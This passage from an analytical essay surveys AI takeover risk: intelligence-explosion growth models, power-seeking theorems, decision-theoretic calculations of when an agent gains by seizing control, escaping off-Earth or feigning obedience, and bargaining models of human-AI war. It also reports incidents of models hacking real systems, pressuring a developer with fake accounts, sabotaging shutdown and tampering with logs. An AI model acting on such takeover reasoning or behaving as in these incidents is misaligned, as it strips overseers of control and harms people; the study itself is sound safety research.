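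Ord thinks it more plausible that growth will speed up as AI replaces people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. This isn't very reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord also notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than in intelligence, since A stands for efficiency. The AIs doing the research could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he regards the model as something like a lower bound.

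### Do ideas run out?

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth would have to stay fast for a long time, and fast growth often doesn't last. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

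He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research as research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

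The b term in the growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that difficulty alone doesn't rule out an explosion. Moore's law can be used to argue that one is possible. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, close to the figure Davidson and colleagues use for hardware. If better chips had supplied all of that effort, progress would have accelerated. But the effort included money and equipment as well as thinking, and adding more AI researchers wouldn't by itself provide the money or equipment.

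Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. We can't tell from a few years of data whether a will stay above b as A grows a thousandfold, and Ord agrees that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The objection is strongest against the prediction of godlike machines, but it matters less for the balance of power, because a party could gain a great deal from a few years of very fast progress even if progress then stopped.

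AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were split on the intelligence explosion argument, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching human level.

### What automated AI research has achieved

By 2026, AI was doing much of the routine work of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person at least 16 hours.

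These figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise much more than the pace of progress. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that research needs computing power as well as labour, and that Anthropic put its overall speed-up "well short of" twofold. METR guesses that progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which could happen within a year or so. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take a productivity increase about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as about fortyfold and gives a lower guess, that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough.

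If a fivefold increase in labour only doubles progress, the value of a in the growth equation is about 0.43, far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. The comparison is rough because overall progress also includes gains from buying more chips, but it is still a reason to doubt that replacing every researcher with AI would set off an explosion while computing power stayed fixed.

Other developers also use AI throughout their research. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. OpenAI reports using it in nearly every part of the company. Widespread use doesn't show how much faster research has become, and Chan and colleagues describe the companies' reporting of key measures as incomplete and uneven.

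AI systems have a mixed record on whole research tasks. Working on their own, they have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety. An automated pipeline has come up with ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Ord thinks writing code may not be the main obstacle in AI research, which also requires choosing the right experiments and inventing new designs.

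AI can therefore take over a large share of the work while the parts people still do limit the pace, and an explosion requires AI to take over those parts too. Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% in about five months suggests that this could change quickly.

### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one party, such as a state, a company or a group of AI systems, to dominate all others. When everyone progresses at the same steady pace, a developer a year behind stays a year behind. If the leader's progress speeds up first, that one-year lead can amount to many years of progress at the earlier pace. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

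The leader would still have to turn better AI into weapons, money or political influence before others caught up or stopped it. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Nuclear weapons would be a harder obstacle. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines or build an impenetrable missile shield, but they also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could work even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it can be used, and rivals might attack early if they saw the balance of power shifting.

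If software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion, power could go to whoever already has the best algorithms and the most chips. Davidson and colleagues think this would probably be someone in the United States, and might be a single company. If progress depends on new chip factories, the leader needs equipment, materials and workers from many countries, each of which has some power to refuse. A group of AI systems would depend on those countries too, unless it could run the factories itself.

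AI systems might be able to gain a decisive advantage in a way that a state couldn't. A misaligned system that helped to design its successor could pass on its own goals, as Ord points out, and the successor could do the same. Developers might then think they were in the lead while the systems they relied on were pursuing other goals.

The length of the period near parity is therefore very important. While machines are roughly as powerful as their human opponents, people can still learn from small failures, switch systems off and make agreements that both sides have reason to keep. Ord warns that squeezing five years of progress into one could skip the minor disasters that usually lead to safety rules. The period also needn't begin when one machine equals one person. On that day, a million copies could be ahead of people in AI research but still unable to run a power station. In the slowest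 scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as factories multiply, which would leave years to respond. Chan and colleagues calculate that research would be ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, and note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

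## When an artificial agent would gain by fighting for control

An AI could fight people for control because control would help it get something else it wanted, even if it didn't hate them or value power for its own sake. This worry rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that makes paperclips will both fail if someone destroys them, so both have a reason to survive. Both also have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals, because a robot that no longer wants paperclips will make fewer of them. And both have a reason to acquire money, energy, computing power and information, which help with almost any goal.

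*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people who want money want to rule the world, either. Predicting human disempowerment therefore requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the leading arguments don't establish it.

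### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future rewards, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much as one now.

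They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Each goal is a reward function R, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with that goal expects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction at the front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

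The theorem is about which actions are best for most goals, but it uses "most" in an unusual sense. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider its permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. One action is better than another for "most" goals if it is better under at least as many permutations as it is worse, so half can be enough. Suppose an agent must end up forever in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. Two of the six permutations give shutdown the 5, and an optimal agent avoids shutdown under the other four. With 999 alternatives to shutdown and no tied rewards, shutdown would be best in only one in a thousand permutations.

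The general result about shutdown holds under these conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's policy is optimal.
- The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so it matters where it ends up but not what happens on the way.
- The agent can never leave the shutdown state, and there is at least one other state where it could stay forever.

Avoiding shutdown is then optimal for at least half of the permutations of every reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three-quarters for one of the small example worlds in the original paper. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for agents that discount the future, but its conditions are harder to meet. The options one action opens up must include a copy of the other action's options, with only the names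 of the states changed, and the agent must have no other way to reach either set.

In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive can lead to thousands of possible end states. Staying alive is therefore better under most permutations, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. But more power isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, the path to the more powerful state is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

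Turner and colleagues state that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents usually can't see everything that matters, training rarely produces optimal policies, and designers try to choose good rewards. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first objects that the theorem doesn't show that an agent would want to disempower people. An agent could avoid shutdown without wanting that, and power in the paper's sense is just the ability to achieve goals, which would be equally useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales. He also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

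He then uses the same counting argument to challenge the theorem. In his example, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. Either this would work, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being off. In the second case, splitting shutdown into a thousand states doesn't change what the agent does, so the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, because the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world.

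Thorstad also denies that permutations show what an agent could easily have been like. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers train an AI towards particular goals, and Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that disempowering people is wrong.

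As evidence, he put an example of Russell's to GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best. In the example, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. GPT-4o refused to consider doing this and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer suggests that crude misreadings of instructions are less likely than people once feared. The answer is much weaker evidence of how a model will act, since a model can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else during a task.

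### The attraction of near-absolute power

The best reply to Thorstad came before his 2026 paper. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney imagines an agent choosing between two positions, each offering a set of gambles over final outcomes. His only assumptions about its goals are that it cares about something, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite.

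An agent choosing between two positions is more likely than not to choose one that offers every gamble the other does and some more. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain of this kind, because a running agent can choose to do nothing, and so has roughly every option that a destroyed one has. These two results don't depend on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't affect them.

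Most real choices, though, involve giving up one option for another, and Tarsney proves that these choices can't always be predicted without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one of the outcomes would choose the first position, because the second leaves a 20% chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes would choose the second, because it offers a 60% chance of that outcome instead of 50%.

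This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try. He thinks the instrumental convergence thesis may predict little in a world where many strong parties keep each other in check. The thesis is therefore most informative when one party could get far ahead of all the others.

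Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI goals will be close to random, and he allows that training might produce systems that dislike power, so Thorstad's point about training still stands. But training also introduces a bias of its own, because developers reward systems for finishing tasks and people sometimes get in the way.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Thorstad and argues that language models have no goals of their own. He argues that living things have a drive to survive because natural selection eliminated those without one, whereas a language model gets its goals from whoever prompts it and absorbs human values from its training text. He is probably right that nothing in a language model resembles hunger or fear. However, the coffee robot's goal also came from someone else, and it still had a reason to avoid destruction. Goals given by others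 are enough for instrumental convergence, so whether a language model would fight for control depends largely on whether the human values it has absorbed control what it does.

### Putting numbers on takeover

*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives an incentive to escape human override without assuming any distribution over goals, which avoids the dispute about random goals. But it acknowledges that an incentive of unknown size doesn't predict behaviour. Saklakov (2026) tries to work out the size in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*.

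In his model, an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. If it obeys, people shut it down with probability p at each step, and after that it earns nothing. It can instead take over immediately. This costs it C, along with the reward for that step, but removes the risk of shutdown forever. The two choices are worth:

obedience = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

takeover = γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, obedience is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25, and takeover is worth 99 − C. The agent gains by fighting if C, the reward it loses by fighting, is less than 48.75 steps of reward. Less patient agents have less to gain. Even if C is zero, an agent facing the same 1% risk prefers takeover only if its discount factor is above about 0.91. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 obeys even with a 50% chance of shutdown per step.

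Saklakov concludes that a misaligned agent would want to remove the threat of shutdown under almost any reward function. This overstates Turner's theorem, on which he relies, because the theorem covers "most" reward functions, which can mean only half of them. He also concludes that aligned agents never fight, but he builds this into his assumptions by representing alignment as an enormous penalty for takeover.

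He also assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, that failure brings the agent no reward, and that the attempt lowers the agent's payoff by C whether or not it succeeds. The expected value of attempting takeover is then 99q − C. If C is zero and the shutdown risk is 1%, the agent gains by trying only if q is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the shutdown risk, with the discount factor still at 0.99.

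| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of obedience | Chance of success needed if the attempt is free | Chance of success needed if the attempt costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.99 | 92% | Never worth it |
| 1% | 50.25 | 51% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.17 | 9% | 19% |

An agent that people rarely shut down should therefore fight only if it is nearly certain to win, while one that expects to be shut down soon has little to lose by fighting even when it will probably fail. This makes indiscriminate shutdowns a risky way to keep control. Saklakov describes a related feedback loop, in which people who know that an AI would gain by fighting have reason to shut it down first, which gives it more reason to fight. He leaves out the possibility of a deal between the two sides, which is central to the bargaining model of war.

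The model also assumes that the agent does just as well without people. If losing human workers, power stations and chip factories halved its reward, even a takeover with no losses from fighting and no chance of failure would be worth only 49.5, slightly less than obedience. Saklakov also holds the losses from fighting and the chance of success fixed, so the agent should either fight immediately or never fight. An agent that expected to grow stronger might do better to wait, and it would look obedient until it acted.

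### Leaving instead of fighting

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, adds a third option to Saklakov's model. An AI could cooperate with people while it built up industry off Earth, perhaps on Mars, and gradually stop depending on them, because machines don't need air, food or mild weather. Its risk of shutdown would fall as it moved its computers and factories out of reach. Fighting early would be especially bad for the AI, because it would still need complex parts from Earth.

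Potapov argues this without numbers, but the model can be used to calculate some. Suppose that leaving takes 50 steps, that the risk of shutdown is 1% per step until then and zero afterwards, and that the move itself causes no losses. Leaving is then worth about 68, compared with 50 for permanent obedience. A takeover with no losses from fighting would now need a 69% chance of success to be the better choice, up from 51% without the option to leave. If leaving took only 20 steps, the takeover would need an 84% chance. A takeover that was certain to succeed without losses would still be better than leaving, so the option to leave mainly deters agents that might lose.

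Potapov also thinks a self-sufficient machine industry in space might take from a few decades to a century to build, and an impatient agent wouldn't wait. People might not let the AI leave Earth if they feared what it would do once they could no longer stop it. Potapov accepts that neither side could easily prove its good intentions, and that how an independent AI treated people would still depend on its goals.

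### What AI systems have done so far

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the failure rate was not four in 481 million.

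Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already described these faults as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer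 to approve malicious code.

This is misaligned behaviour, but it falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent seeking power would take more access than its task required, keep it after the task ended, and do so across unrelated tasks. Anthropic concluded that the models did harm to finish a particular exercise. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, probably because the systems weren't yet sophisticated enough. That review came before these incidents, but Anthropic's conclusion is consistent with it.

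Still, reckless pursuit of a task is similar to instrumental power-seeking. Under instrumental convergence, an agent can seek power simply because it helps with other goals, and a model that breaks into a computer to finish a test is already treating access as a means. But that model has no long future to protect. In Saklakov's model, an agent whose task ends in a few hours has little reason to prevent a shutdown next month, but the same disposition would be much more dangerous in a system with a task lasting years. Potapov cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which some leading models in simple environments occasionally sabotaged a shutdown mechanism when their tasks were unfinished. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, which is closer to resisting oversight than anything Anthropic found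 in its four cases.

Newer models show some sign of improvement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in the first three incidents, only the most recent model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell that someone was testing them. The reason matters because, once takeover can fail, even a misaligned agent may do better to obey. In the example with a 1% chance of shutdown per step, it obeys whenever its chance of success is below about 51%. Good behaviour under close supervision could therefore come from a system that shares its developers' goals, or from one that doesn't but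 has too little chance of winning to make a fight worthwhile.

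## Why humans and machines might go to war even though war is costly

Even an AI that would gain by fighting might gain more from a deal. War destroys things that both sides want, so they have more to divide if they don't fight. Political scientists have long asked why states fight anyway, and the philosopher Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies their answers to machines. He considers AGIs that have goals that conflict with people's, reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He defines war as any large, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal.

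### The bargaining model

Goldstein's model comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, who showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes whatever is left, but the war destroys a share d of the pot. On average, fighting is worth:

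to A: p(1 − d)

to B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

A will accept any share above p(1 − d), and B will let A have any share up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares in between are the bargaining range. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. The width of the range is always d, the fraction that war would destroy.

A deal is possible even if one side is unhappy with what it has. If A controls only 0.2 of the pot, it would rather fight, but B can give it another 0.2, keep 0.6, and still do better than the 0.4 it would expect from war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in this model a party that knows the odds would rather make the necessary concession, however large, than fight.

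If rational parties fight, something must have stopped them from finding a deal or trusting each other to keep it. Goldstein thinks three obstacles are especially likely between humans and machines: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits that could keep a war small.

### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are optimistic about winning. Suppose the machines think they have a 70% chance of winning, people think the machines have a 30% chance, and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. The machines expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, so they demand at least that much. People also expect 0.56, so they will concede no more than 0.44. In general, no deal exists if the two estimates of the machines' chance differ by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the pot that war would destroy. Here that threshold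 is 0.25, and it rises as war becomes more destructive. If war would destroy half the pot, the threshold is 1, so no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and no one has fought a war against machines. The fighting might be over computer networks more than land. Biological weapons that kill people might not affect software, and systems trained to find new strategies could surprise everyone.

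Uncertainty about who would win a war doesn't prevent a peaceful deal if both sides share it. If both think the odds are even, they can divide what they're disputing on that basis. Goldstein replies that machines may analyse the same evidence differently from people, and that many people will be overconfident because they can't imagine AI as anything but a docile tool.

The two sides could try to settle the question by showing each other what they can do, but that has its own dangers. An AI that proved it could break into a power grid might reveal which flaw to repair. A weak AI could also pretend to be strong to get a better deal. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, prove that when military strength is private information, there may be no way of negotiating that guarantees peace. Strong parties will only accept large shares. If claiming to be strong brought a large share at no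 risk, weak parties would claim it too, so only a risk of war can deter bluffing. In their model, the chance of war is at least

1/2 − (combined cost of war) / (α + β)

where α and β are the most that each side's hidden strength can change the odds. If each side's secrets can move the odds by up to 40 percentage points, and war would cost each side a tenth of the pot, the chance of war is at least 1/2 − 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If war cost twice as much, the minimum would fall to zero.

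Disagreement explains how wars start better than why they last. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting the two sides usually understand each other's abilities well. Disagreement also doesn't make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's reasons should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of war, but we can't tell from them by how much.

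### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose people and machines bargain in two rounds, dividing a pot worth 1 in each. People would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first round but only 0.3 in the second. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of each pot, so its expected value to people is 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28.

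If people choose peace, they can get at most the whole pot in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round, the machines need to offer them only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.24, and people attack. If their chance of winning in the second round were 0.5 instead of 0.3, peace could be worth up to 1.40 and they would have reason to accept a deal.

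The attack is bad for both sides and leaves the machines with an average of 0.32. If the machines could commit to giving people the whole first pot and half of the second, people would get 1.5 and the machines 0.5. But the machines will be stronger in the second round, and nothing will make them keep that promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but neither can trust the other to keep it.

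The result also depends on who makes the final offer in the second round. If people make it, they can demand everything the machines would rather give up than fight for.

| People's chance of winning now | Their chance later | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth if machines make the final offer | Most that peace can be worth if people make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
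| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

A moderate shift therefore leads to war only if the stronger side can dictate terms later, but a big enough shift leads to war even if it can't. A more destructive war can make peace the better choice. If war destroyed 30% of the pots instead of 20%, attacking in the second row would be worth only 1.12, while peace could be worth up to 1.21 even if the machines made the final offer.

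Goldstein expects large shifts in power because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may speed up the research that improves them. One of his historical comparisons is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The side growing stronger can also strike first if it expects such an attack.

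Some deals would themselves shift power. People might want a reliable off-switch, and the machines might want permission to improve themselves. Meeting either demand would strengthen one side in every later dispute, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise. Baliga and Sjöström call a version of this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them a reason to come back. They also show that the two sides can escape the trap if power grows smoothly with each concession and the side receiving concessions can at least promise to stay peaceful until the next one. That side gets more as it grows stronger, but only gradually. Self-improvement might fit this pattern if people could approve it in small steps. An off-switch probably doesn't, because one that works only some of the time would be of little use.

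### Limits that both sides recognise

Goldstein's third obstacle affects how bad a war becomes more than whether it starts. Most wars have limits. Armies stop at a river or a border, and they may spare civilians or leave poison gas unused. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such limits work as focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. For example, if two people are offered a prize for naming the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to say 1.

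Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. The table lists people's payoff first.

| | Machines fight a total war | Machines fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| People fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

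Both sides do best if both hold back. But if people hold back and the machines don't, people get nothing. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Focal points can give each side that confidence.

Many of the usual focal points for limiting war require each side to have something similar to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities partly to protect its own. Machines may have no cities, and they may have no civilians either, since any AI system might be able to fight. The computers they run on may be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people.

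Machines' unfamiliarity with human conventions is a real difficulty, but Goldstein probably overstates it. Language models learn from human writing, which includes the Geneva Conventions and Schelling's books, so they may be quite good at guessing which limits people would find obvious. Knowing about a limit doesn't give them a reason to respect it, but they would have one if they also had something to lose, such as data centres, chip factories or the people who keep both running.

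### War between parties that mean well

The parties in these examples need not be malicious, but they do want the same resources. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that fear alone could cause a war. In his scenario, humanity and an AGI are each vulnerable to the other, so the AGI might try to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. Most writers on AI risk have looked for ways to keep an AGI under control. Totschnig thinks this could bring about the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent, because an AGI has more to fear from people who are trying to control it.

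Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, explain that Totschnig also uses a stag hunt, in which humanity and an AGI could each eliminate the other. Both would rather live in peace, but each might attack because it can't rule out an attack by the other. Totschnig proposes that humanity surrender first, which he argues is its best option if the chance that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

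Fear can lead to war even when both sides would rather have peace. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's models, whoever strikes first is more likely to win, and neither side knows how much the other would dislike attacking. A few parties would attack no matter what. Parties that only slightly prefer peace then attack because they might be facing one of those few, which gives parties that prefer peace more strongly a reason to attack as well. Under some conditions, everyone attacks even though determined aggressors are very rare.

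Mossakowski and Grass reply that Totschnig leaves out too much by letting each side move only once and choose only between attack and surrender. They think people could build trust by giving AI systems more authority in stages as they prove cooperative, and by negotiating with them throughout. Baliga and Sjöström's work gives this reply some support. When each side in their model openly decides whether to mobilise before any attack, a side can show that it is peaceful by not mobilising, which can prevent war. But this works only if determined aggressors are rare enough, because a side that hasn't mobilised is easier to defeat.

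People would find the size of that risk hardest to judge. A misaligned AI that was waiting for its chance could behave cooperatively at every stage, and surrender would be very hard to reverse if people turned out to be wrong. Totschnig is right that people shouldn't threaten an AI that can seriously hurt them unless they have to. But his argument is much weaker against controlling systems that can't yet do harm on that scale, because the vulnerability isn't mutual. It also depends on whoever strikes first gaining a large advantage. An AI with backups all over the world has much less reason to fear a sudden attack than one whose copies all run in a few data centres.

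### Would there be two sides?

The bargaining model has two parties, but there may be many AI systems with different owners and goals. Goldstein suggests that they might begin to act together by striking against companies that use AI labour, then pool money for research, and eventually set up their own police forces and taxes. He adds that they wouldn't need a government to fight, since most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised AI systems could fight as guerrillas. In his view, the model applies to a single superintelligence, a swarm of copies or a coalition of different systems, as long as it can gather enough power.

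People aren't a single party either. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) address the risk that some states will try to dominate the others through AI, and propose that states deter each other from trying. Among rival states, an AI might be one state's weapon or another's ally, as some Indigenous peoples were allies of Cortés, and a war of all people against all machines would be unlikely. Goldstein also mentions that leaders could blame AI for unemployment and start a conflict to distract voters. Such a war might benefit the leaders even if it hurt their country, which can't happen in a model where each side has a single set of interests.

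Having more parties doesn't necessarily make peace easier, however. A treaty binds only the governments and groups of AI systems that sign it. Powell describes a related problem in which factions within a country can't commit to a way of dividing what it has, which leads to a war that wouldn't happen if each country were a single actor. Divisions among humans and among AI systems therefore make one huge war less likely, but smaller wars could still easily break out.

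Civil war may also be the better comparison because the sides in a civil war, unlike two states, can't keep separate armies if they settle. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Barbara Walter for this observation. Rebels who disarm have to trust the government afterwards. AI systems that run on human-owned computers and accept an off-switch would have to trust humans in much the same way.

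### If one side is far stronger

Goldstein's argument, like his work with Salib, applies when neither side can reliably overwhelm the other. That might not stay true for long. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks can't contain or manage AGI.

In the bargaining model, very unequal parties can still reach a deal that avoids war, but it would leave the weaker side with almost nothing. If the machines had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 1% of what was at stake, they would accept any deal that gave them at least 98%, and people would get between 1% and 2%.

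If machines pass through the middle range of capability in a few months, there may be too little time to negotiate, and people who see this coming have more reason to act early. While machines are still weak, however, people can act early without going to war by declining to train the next system, which is much less destructive than bombing it.

### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes better tests of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems work, war games, and systems that analyse evidence much as people do. These would help the two sides agree on their chances of winning a war, but better information can also make war more likely. Baliga and Sjöström describe a country that refuses weapons inspections whether or not it is armed, because finding weapons might frighten a neighbour into attacking and finding none might tempt a greedy neighbour to attack. Powell adds that Britain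 went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain that Hitler wanted more than it would ever concede. Testing could likewise reveal that an AI's goals leave no room for a deal, though it is better to learn this while the AI is weak.

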